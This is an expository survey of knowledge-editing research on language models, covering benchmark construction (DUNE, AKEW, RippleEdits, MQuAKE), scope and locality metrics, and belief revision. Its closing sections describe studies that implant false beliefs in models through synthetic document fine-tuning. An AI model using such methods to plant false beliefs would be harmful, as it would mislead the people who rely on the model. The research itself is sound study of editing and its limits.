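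General rules are the strongest reason to write edits as sentences, although some of DUNE's scientific principles would fit into a triple. "A meter stick measures length or distance" would fit, but the statement that a tiger population without males will die out would not, because it is conditional. Both are tested with the same kind of query. The one for the metre stick describes a class studying maple trees and asks what the pupils can measure with it: the mass of a leaf, the volume of the sap, the length of a branch or the temperature of the bark. The rule covers countless questions like this one, so any list of edit queries is only a sample.

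### Edits and instructions

"Answer in French" is also an edit under DUNE's definition, although most people would call it an instruction. Akyürek and colleagues come close to accepting this, since they place the edit in the prompt as an instruction in their gold-edit condition and conclude that the success of simple retrieval makes it harder to distinguish editing a model from giving it text to consult.

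Other researchers count only changes to the model's weights as edits. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything is Editable*, write that supplying the new text in the prompt is "akin to 'cheating'", because the task becomes reading comprehension and the model's internal knowledge doesn't change. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AKEW*, likewise contrast such methods with "really editing" the parameters. On this view, putting "Leo XIV is the pope" in the prompt is an instruction, not an edit. The distinction is reasonable for someone studying how models store facts, but it makes no difference to a user who only wants the right name.

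Two practical conditions distinguish edits from instructions better than the location of the change does. An edit should persist in later conversations without anyone repeating it, and it should not change answers outside its scope. Stored text can meet both conditions, but an instruction typed into a single conversation fails the first. DUNE's formal definition includes neither condition, though the paper's general description of editing includes the second, and the benchmark's locality queries test it.

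Akyürek and colleagues' reason for using sentences is also a defence of the loose boundary. They call natural language "a unifying medium" because a sentence can express any triple, as well as many requests that no triple can, so researchers can put all of them through the same system and compare the results. The inputs are uniform enough that a retrieval system can store a sum and a warning against a stereotype in the same list. The results are less uniform, because DUNE reports the percentage of correct answers for three kinds of edit and the percentage of biased answers for the fourth.

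### How Akyürek and colleagues built DUNE

The benchmark contains 951 edits and 10,129 queries. The bias edits come in two sets, which the paper calls splits.

| Part of DUNE | Edits | Edit queries | Locality queries | Valid in a sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific principles | 223 | 1,508 | 600 | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 184 | 1,065 | 564 | 97% |
| New information | 200 | 1,000 | 621 | 95% |
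| Bias, split I | 144 | 919 | 900 | 100% |
| Bias, split II | 200 | 1,600 | 1,352 | 94% |
| Total | 951 | 6,092 | 4,037 | |

Language models wrote most of this text. For the bias edits, the team took questions from two existing tests of prejudice, BBQ and BBNLI, asked GPT-3.5 why the stereotypical answer was wrong, and used its explanation as the edit. They then gave GPT-3.5 the edit as a "guideline" and had it write more questions that might draw out the same stereotype. In split I, the biased answer names a person, such as "the woman", and in split II it is usually "yes".

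The scientific edits came from ARC, a collection of school exam questions. GPT-4 was given a question with its answer and asked what a teacher should tell pupils so they could solve it. It then wrote new multiple-choice questions on the same principle. For new information, the team used Wikipedia to collect 200 short descriptions of events in 2022, covering world news and six countries, and GPT-4 wrote five questions about each.

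A program generated the equations for the arithmetic edits without a language model, by combining random numbers and operations and discarding negative and fractional results. GPT-4 then turned the equations into word problems. To check them, the team had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and compared its answer with the equation's result.

The locality queries came from unused ARC questions, other questions in the two bias tests, events before September 2021 and word problems based on different sums. No edit in DUNE should change the answer to any of them, so an evaluator can apply all 951 edits at once and still use every query.

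Two people then checked samples of the data. They counted an item as valid if the query was a reasonable test of the edit, the listed answer was right (or, for bias, contradicted the edit) and the wording was clear. On an initial 20 items from each part, they agreed 94 percent of the time before discussion. The percentages in the table come from larger samples of 100. In split I, 13 of the first 100 items failed, so the annotators went through the whole set and removed the bad ones. The perfect result in the table is from after this clean-up. They did not do the same for split II. If its sample is typical, almost 100 of its 1,600 edit queries are faulty, so differences of a few points between methods on that split deserve some caution.

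Akyürek and colleagues describe DUNE as independent of any model, meaning that they did not build its edits from one system's errors. The same test can therefore be given to a new model. But DUNE still depends partly on GPT-4, which wrote many of the questions, and the check on the word problems favoured those GPT-4 could solve. This makes its score of 90 percent on them before any editing less surprising, and that score left little room for an edit to help.

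The experiments compared six conditions: the unedited model, fine-tuning, BM25, retrieval by embeddings, SERAC, and the gold edit in context. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, Llama 2 7B Chat and several sizes of Flan-T5, a family of smaller open models. The experiments did not include ROME and MEMIT, which accept only triples. The paper's finding that retrieval can outperform specialised editing techniques is therefore based on comparisons with fine-tuning and an adapted SERAC.

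Besides preferences, the DUNE paper lists withdrawing an edit and combining edits as things the benchmark does not test. A user may find out that an edit was wrong. A system that stores edits as text can simply delete the sentence, but one that changed the weights needs a record of the change or a second edit. DUNE also has no query that requires two edits together. If a shop's total bill depended on two corrected sums, for instance, a system that retrieves one edit at a time could fail even if it handled each sum well on its own.

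### Longer texts, and what later benchmarks count as an edit

Later research on free-text editing mostly moved to longer passages, without settling on one definition of an edit. Wu and colleagues' AKEW benchmark still treats a single fact as the unit of editing, but varies the form in which the editor receives it. The same update appears as a triple, as a paragraph containing the fact, and as a list of triples that ChatGPT extracted from the paragraph. The test question stays the same, so AKEW is a fairly direct check on how much worse editors perform when given text instead of triples.

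Two of its datasets use invented facts, such as the truck maker Iveco producing the iPhone 5, each with a paragraph written by ChatGPT. The third, WikiUpdate, has 1,067 real changes with text from Wikipedia. It pairs whoever held a position just before April 2021 with the latest holder, so Britain's prime minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, skipping Liz Truss. The table shows the percentage of edits to the model GPT-J that succeeded when made one at a time. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training small added matrices.

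| Method | CounterFact: triple | Paragraph | Extracted triples | WikiUpdate: triple | Paragraph | Extracted triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 86.0 | 17.9 | 21.2 | 91.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| ROME | 99.6 | – | 16.7 | 99.6 | – | 2.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | – | 16.3 | 99.8 | – | 2.3 |
| IKE | 89.6 | 74.2 | 47.1 | 99.1 | 76.1 | 29.4 |

ROME and MEMIT have no result for paragraphs because they can't take them as input. Extracting triples from the paragraphs lets both methods run, but their scores still fall sharply. Wu and colleagues examined 100 of MEMIT's failures on CounterFact and attributed only 22 percent to bad extraction. In the rest, the model gave the old answer or, more often, an irrelevant one. For example, one triple was extracted correctly, stating that Aerosvit Airlines "was founded in" Paris, but the edited model completed "Aerosvit Airlines formed in" with "1992". A paragraph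 yields about six triples in CounterFact and 14 in WikiUpdate, and the methods seem to struggle with several related facts at once. Each paragraph also contains more information than the single triple it is compared with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

Deng and colleagues object that AKEW uses a text only to change a fact about an entity. In their own benchmark, UnKEBench, the text itself is the edit. Each of its 1,000 invented passages consists of a question and a long answer that the edited model should produce. Their method, UnKE, changes the model's internal vector at the last token of the question, without locating a subject, and then trains one whole layer to produce the changed vector. The older methods depend a good deal on locating the subject. On one set of factual questions, ROME's accuracy fell from 77.9 to 44.1 percent when it used the last token instead.

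With UnKE, Llama 2 7B reproduced the passages almost word for word, scoring 98.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences. On short questions about the same passages, which a user would be likely to ask, it scored only 42.5, compared with 94.6 when the passage was in the prompt. A model can therefore meet this definition of an edited model and still be unable to use most of what it recites.

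Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, go furthest on format. For them, an edit is any prompt X with any desired output Y, including code, poetry and mathematical working. Methods that change one internal vector have trouble with long outputs, because a change at one point in the question has less and less influence on words further along. AnyEdit splits Y into K chunks, typically of 40 or 50 tokens, and changes one vector for each. The authors justify this with a result from information theory, but the idea is also visible in ordinary probabilities:

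P(Y | X) = P(Y₁ | X) × P(Y₂ | X, Y₁) × … × P(Yₖ | X, Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁), with k = K

Each factor is the probability of one chunk, given the question and the chunks before it. If every edit raises its own factor, the whole text becomes more likely. On UnKEBench with Llama 3 8B, AnyEdit scored 93.0 on ROUGE-L, while MEMIT scored 30.5 and the unedited model 23.7. Jiang and colleagues also made EditEverything, a dataset with outputs of up to 458 tokens from mathematics, programming, chemistry, news and poetry.

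AnyEdit's definition is narrower than DUNE's in one respect, although it looks broader overall. A mathematical edit in EditEverything is the full solution to one word problem, and the tests compare the model's output with that solution when someone asks the original question, a rewording or a part of it. In DUNE, the edit is a bare equation and the test is an unseen problem. A model that had memorised the answer about Jasmine's T-shirts could do well on EditEverything's tests and still be unable to solve a problem about another shop with the same sum.

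Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests of the longer format did not cover rewordings or unrelated facts. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, added locality queries to both UnKEBench and AKEW. They also questioned the very poor results of fine-tuning in earlier comparisons and identified four factors that could affect them. With a better set-up, fine-tuning beat the leading specialised methods at making many edits together, by an average of 6.8 points, rising to 10.8 with larger batches. AKEW remains in use, though not always with its original test. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) uses AKEW's 975 CounterFact passages but scores answers by their similarity to a reference text, whereas Wu and colleagues counted correct answers.

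## Which answers should change and which should stay the same

Judging an answer after an edit requires first deciding whether the edit should have changed it. An edit's scope is the set of questions whose answers it should change. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of the edit "13 plus 62 is 75". Its scope includes a word problem about two baskets, one with 13 apples and the other with 62. It does not include the question "Approximately, how many apples are there in 100 lbs?", which also asks for a number of apples but has nothing to do with the sum.

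### Reliability, generality, portability and locality

Let S(e) be the scope of an edit e, and let aₑ(q) be the right answer to a question q once the edit holds. A perfectly edited model M′ would satisfy

M′(q) = aₑ(q) for every q in S(e)

M′(q) = M(q) for every other q

Evaluators can't ask every question, so they take samples from both sides of the boundary. Ren and colleagues take four samples and calculate a score from each. For n edits, with prompts xᵢ and new answers yᵢ, the first score is

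Reliability = (1/n) Σ 1[M′(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The other scores are averages of the same kind.

| Measure | Test questions | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The prompts used for the edits | M′(x) = y |
| Generality | Rewordings of those prompts | M′(q) = y |
| Portability | Questions that need further reasoning from the edit | M′(q) = aₑ(q) |
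| Locality | Questions outside the scope | M′(q) = M(q) |

Evaluations have to measure locality alongside the other metrics because a model that answered "75" to everything would do very well on the basket problem, and an unedited model would have perfect locality.

Authors disagree about what counts as generality. Ren and colleagues limit it to rewordings and count aliases, reversed relations and causal consequences as portability. *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes all consequences of an edit in generality and has no separate measure of portability. This choice can change a score a lot. Ren and colleagues found that after a long series of zsRE edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.5 percent on generality and 8.6 percent on portability. If half the generality questions had been about consequences, the same model would have scored about 32 percent on generality.

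### One triple and ten questions

Suppose a model's output gives Leo XIV's citizenship only as American, and someone edits the model to add that he is also a citizen of Peru. The added fact is the triple (Leo XIV, citizenship, Peru), with subject s, relation r and new object o*. The table uses this edit to illustrate the main question types that Chen and colleagues bring together from earlier benchmarks. A prime marks a subject or relation different from the one in the edit.

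| Type of question | Pattern | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | (s, r, ?) | Of which South American country is Leo XIV a citizen? | Peru |
| Rewording | (s, r, ?) | Which South American country has granted Leo XIV citizenship? | Peru |
| Two steps, edit first | (s, r, o*), then (o*, r′, ?) | What is the capital of the South American country of which Leo XIV is a citizen? | Lima |
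| Two steps, edit second | (s′, r′, s), then (s, r, ?) | Of which South American country is the head of the Catholic Church a citizen? | Peru |
| Reversed relation | (?, r, o*) | Which pope is a citizen of Peru? | Leo XIV |
| Alias | (other name for s, r, ?) | Of which South American country is Robert Prevost a citizen? | Peru |
| Same subject, other relation | (s, r′, ?) | In which city was Leo XIV born? | Chicago |
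| Same relation, other subject | (s′, r, ?) | Of which South American country was Pope Francis a citizen? | Argentina |
| Same object, other relation | (o*, r′, ?) | What is the most widely spoken language in Peru? | Spanish |
| Several correct objects | (s, r, ?), excluding o* | Of which North American country is Leo XIV a citizen? | United States |

The edit should change the model's answers to the first six questions but not to the last four. An evaluator can also combine question types. For example, "Which pope is a citizen of the country whose capital is Lima?" reverses the relation and adds a step.

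The reversed question asks for a pope because "Who is a citizen of Peru?" has millions of right answers. The last question in the table checks whether the model has forgotten a correct object. Meng and colleagues' test of success, which compares the probabilities of the new and old objects, would be misleading here because an editor would score better by making "United States" less likely, although that answer is still correct.

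The term "relation specificity" can mislead because papers define it differently. For Chen and colleagues, it means that the same relation stays unchanged for other subjects, such as Pope Francis's citizenship. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use it to mean that other relations of the same subject stay unchanged, such as Leo XIV's birthplace.

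### Ripple effects

Neither zsRE nor CounterFact tested the consequences of an edit. *MQuAKE* (2023) added questions that use an edited fact as one step in a chain. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer when asked who the prime minister is married to. In its tests, edited models recalled the new facts accurately but did very badly on these chained questions.

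A model may answer a two-step question wrongly because it has lost one of the facts or because it has failed to combine them. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore scores each step separately as well as the whole question, using 240 questions in which the edit supplies the first step and 359 in which it supplies the second. According to *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024), one reason for failure is that an edit made with a single-step prompt can leave the old fact in deeper layers, which the model uses for later steps.

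Cohen and colleagues treat a model's knowledge as a collection K of triples. They formally define the ripple effect R(δ) of an edit δ as the set of triples that the model must add, change or delete for K to describe the world after the edit. The size of this set, |R(δ)|, is the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit, because it would also change the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in the city. Giving the musician Prince another sibling would affect far fewer facts.

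Their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers facts within two steps of the edit. Four of its six question types test for changes: logical consequences (including some reversed relations), aliases and the two kinds of two-step question. The other two check that the subject's other relations and other correct objects are unchanged. The team wrote templates and rules by hand for 54 relations to generate the questions. Under one rule, changing a person's mother may also change their siblings, aunts and uncles. The scores include only edits that took effect and only test facts that the model knew beforehand, so failed edits and missing background knowledge can't explain a low score.

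The weight-editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 percent. At least 86.8 percent of answers about aliases were correct in every setting, but logical consequences were much harder for some subjects than for others. ROME on GPT-J got 53.8 percent of them right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on them. A simple alternative that put the edit in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA 7B.

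The errors show that an edit can disturb a related fact without correcting it. In a sample of LLaMA's failures after ROME edits, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5 percent of cases. In 45 percent it gave a non-answer such as "unknown", and in the other 34.5 percent it produced a wrong object or unrelated text.

Some authors also use "ripple effect" for unwanted changes to other facts. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) is mainly about these changes and attributes them to correlations in the model's internal representations. An edit can therefore change a logically unrelated fact if the model's representations of the two facts are correlated. *ChainEdit* (2025) distinguishes harmful from beneficial ripple effects and describes logical consequences as the most challenging category.

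It isn't always obvious what should change after an edit, even for a simple family relation. In Cohen and colleagues' example, Prince gains an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe, and Prince's mother should stay the same. But the paper also gives a rule that siblings share a mother. The example and the rule are compatible only if Carminowe's mother changes, which the edit doesn't specify.

Scope is even harder to define when several edits apply at once. In *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited a widely used set of 3,000 MQuAKE cases. One case makes the actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen. Another, meant to test unedited knowledge, includes a question that depends on his citizenship, but its listed answer assumes the old one, so a model that applied the edit correctly would be marked wrong. With edits from only 100 cases in force, this problem affected 2,013 of the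 3,000 cases. MQuAKE's original procedure avoids the problem by testing only the edited cases, but that also hides damage to everything else. Edited cases can also conflict with each other. With the edits from all 3,000 cases in force, 998 cases had a listed answer that another case's edit had made wrong.

The audit also found 672 cases in which every version of the question left out part of the chain. One was supposed to ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three versions asked about Mohler's own religion. An edit that changes his employer should change the answer to the intended question, but not to the question the model was given.

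### Deriving questions from logical rules

Cohen and colleagues wrote their rules by hand and noted that it was unclear how to determine automatically which triples an edit should affect. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026), Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues tried to automate this step. They took 1,000 questions from each of two editing datasets, MQuAKE and MLaKE. Software picked out the names in each question and collected triples about them from DBpedia, a public database. Dropping questions without a usable name left 961 from MQuAKE and 831 from MLaKE.

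A program called AMIE3 then searched the triples for recurring patterns and wrote them as rules, such as

spouse(X, Y) ∧ citizenship(X, Z) ⇒ nationality(Y, Z)

Under one rule, if X is married to Y and is a citizen of Z, then Y has the nationality of Z. For each original question, a language model received relevant rules and triples and wrote a new question with its answer. In the paper's main example, an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from the United Kingdom to Australia, so the expected answer to the derived question "What is the nationality of Valerie Hobson's husband?" changes to Australian.

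Moteu Ngoli and colleagues tested three editors on versions of GPT-2. Besides ROME, they used constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far the weights may move, and Knowledge Neurons, which looks for the individual units that represent a fact and adjusts them. They scored the answers with F1, a measure of shared words. If P is the share of the model's words that appear in the expected answer, and R is the share of the expected words that the model gives, then

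F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows F1 as a percentage for questions about the edited fact itself (direct) and for questions produced from the rules (derived).

| Editor | Model | MLaKE: direct | MLaKE: derived | MQuAKE: direct | MQuAKE: derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | GPT-2 Medium | 15.18 | 0.90 | 4.97 | 0.01 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | GPT-2 Large | 24.58 | 0.45 | 9.10 | 0.28 |
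| ROME | GPT-2 Medium | 16.36 | 8.67 | 4.21 | 1.91 |
| ROME | GPT-2 Large | 10.23 | 6.08 | 2.13 | 2.42 |
| Knowledge Neurons | GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 14.26 | 4.67 | 18.53 |

The largest gap is 24 points, for constrained fine-tuning of GPT-2 Large on MLaKE. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues conclude that editing methods can insert a fact accurately but often fail to insert what follows from it. The direct scores give little support to the claim of accuracy, since even the best is below 25 percent. Cohen and colleagues excluded failed edits because an edit that hasn't taken effect can't have consequences.

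Knowledge Neurons shows the opposite pattern, which the paper interprets as good generalisation. But an editor that scores 1.34 percent on the edited facts can hardly have generalised them to other facts. More likely, GPT-2 XL could answer some derived questions without the edit. For example, one sample question asks for Carl Sagan's occupation, and the expected answer is "author". Scores for the unedited models would help show which explanation is right, but the results tables don't include them.

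The rules AMIE3 finds are common patterns in a database and may not be logically necessary. Married couples often share a nationality, but Hobson could become Australian without her husband doing so. A model that still called him British would lose a point for a reasonable answer. Automation makes questions about consequences easier to write, but someone still has to check that the consequences follow from the edit.

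### Scope without a triple

When an edit is a triple, an evaluator can at least search a database for facts that share its subject, relation or object. Other kinds of edit can't be looked up this way, so deciding their scope takes more judgement. In the table below, the questions about Siberian tigers, the furniture company and rates of addiction come from DUNE, and the question about the theatre is a shorter version of one in DUNE.

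| Edit | Clearly in scope | Disputed | Clearly outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 + 62 = 75 | Two baskets hold 13 and 62 apples. How many is that? | What is 13 + 63? | How many apples are there in 100 lbs? |
| Without males, a tiger population dies out. | What will happen if the only Siberian tigers left are female? | What will happen if the only lions left are female? | Which division of a furniture company gets the furniture to the shops? |
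| It is wrong to assume that Black people are naturally prone to drug use. | A Black student and a white student are late for class. Who has taken drugs? | Are Black people more likely than white people to become addicted to drugs? | Outside a theatre, a Jewish man was lost and a Black man wanted to buy meth. Who wanted drugs? |

The equation clearly implies others, such as 62 + 13 = 75 and 75 − 62 = 13. The sum 13 + 63 is only one step further, and a user who had just corrected the model might well expect it to get that right too. DUNE takes a narrower view of what should change. One of its locality queries asks how many cookbooks two friends have if one owns 372 and the other 246. If an edit made the model better at addition in general, it might now give the correct total of 618. Under the formula M′(q) = M(q), that improvement would count as damage. DUNE avoids this problem by comparing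 the answer with the correct total.

When an edit introduces a false equation, logic sets no limit on which other answers should change. Suppose an edit changes the answer to 13 + 62 to 76. The ordinary rules of arithmetic still give 75, so 75 = 76, and subtracting 75 from both sides gives 0 = 1. Every whole number then equals every other. By contrast, an evaluator can invent a medical career for Pierre Curie and list a limited number of related facts that should change. For a false sum, someone has to choose a workable scope, such as the exact sum and word problems that use it.

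The principle about tigers clearly covers Siberian tigers. Whether it covers lions is disputed, because the sentence doesn't mention them, although the biological reason behind it applies to them equally. That reason doesn't extend to every animal, because some species of whiptail lizard are all female and reproduce without mating. A model that applied the edit to these lizards would be overgeneralizing, so a question about them would be a demanding test of locality. The furniture question is a much easier test because it has nothing to do with reproduction.

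The scope of the edit about drug use is the hardest to define. The question about the two students is in scope because it gives no evidence about either of them, so the model could name one only by relying on a stereotype. The theatre question is out of scope because its text states who wanted the drugs. Akyürek and colleagues treat the question about rates of addiction as in scope and count "yes" as the biased answer. But health surveys could answer that question, while the edit is directed against a claim about natural susceptibility. Some users would want the model to report the evidence, and others would see any ranking of the two groups as the harm they had asked it to avoid.

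One of DUNE's locality queries also compares Black and white people: "Is there a real economic divide between Black and white households?" The correct answer is "yes", and the edits should not change it. A sentence before this question describes the wealth gap between the two groups, so the model has evidence to rely on, but the addiction question has no such sentence. Whether the addiction question belongs in scope therefore depends partly on whether the model may use evidence from its training, which the edit doesn't specify.

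## What a model should believe after an edit, and how to tell whether it does

Even when we know which answers an edit should change, we may not know what they should change to. If a model learns that a newly discovered animal has a backbone, it should revise its estimate of how likely the animal is to be venomous, but few people could say by how much. Hase and colleagues use this example to argue that knowledge editing inherits the old philosophical problem of belief revision, which is how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new.

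The classical theory, published in 1985 and known as AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, requires an agent's beliefs to stay logically consistent. When a new belief contradicts old ones, the agent should give up the beliefs that explain and inform least. Philosophers have proposed many ways to choose those beliefs but have not agreed on one. AGM also covers only full belief, so an agent either believes something or doesn't. Bayesian theories add degrees of belief, or credences, between 0 and 1. Hase and colleagues take the Bayesian theories as the standard, mainly because an agent that follows the laws of probability does systematically better at betting on future events.

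### What an edit leaves unsaid

The right response to new information depends on what an agent already believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox, which the philosopher Carl Hempel described in 1945. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A green apple fits the second sentence, so it seems to support the first, even though apples seem irrelevant to ravens. The puzzle goes away once the agent has a belief about how many objects exist. If every raven so far has been black and only one object remains unseen, finding that it is a green apple proves the claim. If billions remain unseen, the apple adds almost nothing. Two agents who disagree about how many objects exist can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple.

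Language models also differ in their background beliefs, so an apparent failure of an edit may follow reasonably from something else the model has learned. Suppose an edit moves a company's headquarters to Geneva, but the model wrongly places Geneva in France. The model will then name the wrong country for the company even if the edit worked. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by checking the background facts first, as Hase and colleagues recommend. The RippleEdits benchmark already leaves out questions that depend on facts the model did not know. Such checks help less with background beliefs that no one thinks to test.

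Some edits fit several possible worlds. If an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both citizens of a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it isn't clear which of these is most similar. More ordinary corrections raise the same difficulty, such as "The prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street," which leaves the new home unspecified.

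An evaluator can respond by testing for consistency instead of a particular answer. For example, the edited model should give the same probability to Obama being American as to Trudeau being American. The person making the edit can also describe it in more detail than a triple allows. Slocum and colleagues generate their synthetic documents from long descriptions, which are partly meant to settle questions of this kind. If the edit is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, a long description can specify whether the length of a year changes or something keeps it the same.

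More detail helps little when nobody knows what an edit would imply. Hase and colleagues give the example of teaching a model that the moon is made of cheese. It is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would then have brought back cheese and reported it as rock, or how the cheese came to be in the solar system. The team wants editing methods to handle such cases because developers should be able to correct any belief, however central it is to the model's other knowledge.

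The best reply is that real corrections are rarely this absurd. Hase and colleagues accept that developers would normally make only true or beneficial edits, and that it may be unreasonable to expect any revision procedure to handle 2 + 2 = 5. An absurd edit can still serve as a stress test if the questions stay close to it, such as what a drill on the moon would bring up. No one can specify the correct answers to questions about its more distant consequences.

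An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without a source, and the right response depends on who made the claim. A model should accept a developer's correction but doubt a stranger's claim in a chat, and editing benchmarks don't distinguish between the two. The way an edit is made partly indicates its source, because normally only an authorised person can change a model's weights or its list of stored edits. But a system that retrieves an edit places it in the prompt, where it may look much like a user's claim.

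Stating the source inside the edit may not help much either, at least in training. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their synthetic documents to make the people and institutions in them seem more or less credible, but this had no strong effect on how firmly the model adopted the claim.

### A test against a Bayesian ideal

Since even experts may disagree about the venomous vertebrate, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right probabilities. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, covering ten relations in five pairs. In each pair, one relation affects the other. For example, where people studied affects their occupation, and where they were born affects their citizenship. A program turned the facts into simple sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". It wrote ten sentences for each subject and relation. At least six named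 the true object, and the rest could name a wrong one. The team trained a small model with 83 million parameters from scratch on this text until it had memorised more than 90 percent of the facts.

The Bayesian model learns from the same text by counting. It begins by treating all K possible objects as equally likely. After N sentences about a subject and relation, of which n name a particular object o, the probability of that object is

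P(o) = (1 + n) / (K + N)

An edit counts as adding a batch of sentences that support the new object. The batch contains either 1,000 sentences or the smallest number that raises the new object's probability to at least 0.95.

A toy version has only two schools and two occupations. Suppose that eight of the ten sentences about Arthur Green's education name a school of architecture and two name a school of music. Before the edit,

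P(architecture school) = (1 + 8) / (2 + 10) = 0.75

and the music school has the remaining 0.25. Now an edit states that he went to the music school. If it counts as m extra sentences, the probability of the music school becomes

P(music school) = (1 + 2 + m) / (2 + 10 + m)

This reaches 0.95 when m is 168, since 171 / 180 = 0.95.

The edit says nothing about his occupation, but the Bayesian model can work it out by averaging over the schools. Suppose that, across everyone in the text, the chance of being an architect is 0.90 for people from the architecture school and 0.05 for those from the music school. Then

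P(architect) before the edit = 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.69

P(architect) after the edit = 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.09

His most likely occupation is now musician, with a probability of about 0.91. A language model that accepts the edit but still answers "architect" has not revised its beliefs the way the Bayesian model does.

Hase and colleagues made 5,000 test cases of this kind and edited the language model with a very small version of LoRA fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of the language model's answers that matched the most probable answer under the Bayesian model. The last two columns cover only edits that should change the answer about the related fact, as in the toy example.

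| Question | All edits: before | All edits: after | Related answer should change: before | Related answer should change: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 96 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Related fact about the same subject | 93 | 76 | 97 | 1 |
| Same relation, another subject | 92 | 91 | 91 | 90 |
| Related fact about another subject | 92 | 92 | 98 | 98 |

The model learned every edited fact and kept almost all its answers about other subjects. But when a related answer should have changed, the model was right only 1 percent of the time. In one case, the team edited the model to say that Grace Stone Coates studied at San Salvador University. Its most likely answer for her occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but it didn't. The model also still didn't rate the new sentence about her education as true when the words "is true" followed it. This last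 failure is weaker evidence about editing, because the model handled "true", "not", "and" and "or" badly before any edit.

Hase and colleagues tested only one editing method, on a model too small to have some basic logical abilities, and they accept that a larger model might do better. The result also depends on treating the Bayesian model as the ideal. In the real world, someone whom many sources call an architect is probably still an architect, even if those sources were wrong about the school. The Bayesian model leaves this out because, in the world it describes, the school alone determines the chances of each occupation. The language model had to learn that rule from the text, and it had also memorised each person's occupation separately. The 1 percent is therefore strong evidence that the edit did not spread, but weaker evidence that it should have spread as far as the Bayesian model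 implies.

The test also treats the probability a model gives a word as the model's degree of belief, which may not suit a commercial assistant. A model can express 80 percent confidence that *Cowboy Carter* is Beyoncé's latest album by giving the title a probability of 0.8. It can also give the title a probability near 1 and then write "I am 80% sure of it". An edit that raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.95 in the first case may not change the confidence a model states in words, and Hase and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows which of the two better reflects what a model has learned.

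The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes a roughly comparable experiment with larger models. It reports using synthetic document fine-tuning to train two Llama 3 models on three false claims. A probe, which estimates from a model's internal vectors whether the model treats a statement as true, then gave a probability for each claim and for 20 related statements that the claim should make more likely. The table shows the average changes in these probabilities.

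| Implanted claim | 3B model: claim | 3B model: related | 8B model: claim | 8B model: related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Discovery of a new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematics that varies from place to place | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The larger model was no better at carrying a claim over to related statements, although it left unrelated ones more stable. With so few statements and only two models, this is weak evidence about the effect of model size, but it suggests that the narrow effect Hase and colleagues found is not limited to tiny models or to LoRA edits of single sentences.

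### Measuring how deep a belief goes

Slocum and colleagues ask, more loosely, how far a claim implanted in an ordinary large model behaves like one learned in normal training. They call this belief depth and look for three signs of it. The first is generality, by which they mean that the model uses the claim in related tasks, which is closer to what other authors call portability. The second is robustness, which means that the model keeps to the claim when challenged. The third is that the model represents the claim internally in the same way as true statements.

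They tested 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | In August 2022 Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution. |
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The United States abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days. |

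The team implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using a system prompt, AlphaEdit or synthetic document fine-tuning. Claude wrote 20 persuasive versions of the system prompt, and the team kept the most effective one.

The tests of generality use tasks that involve the claim only indirectly. For the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, answering a question about safety rules in commercial kitchens, and roughly estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Claude then judged whether each answer fit the false claim or the truth, and the team set aside unclear answers. Prompting and synthetic documents both usually led the model to use the claim, though less reliably when the claim was egregious, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so.

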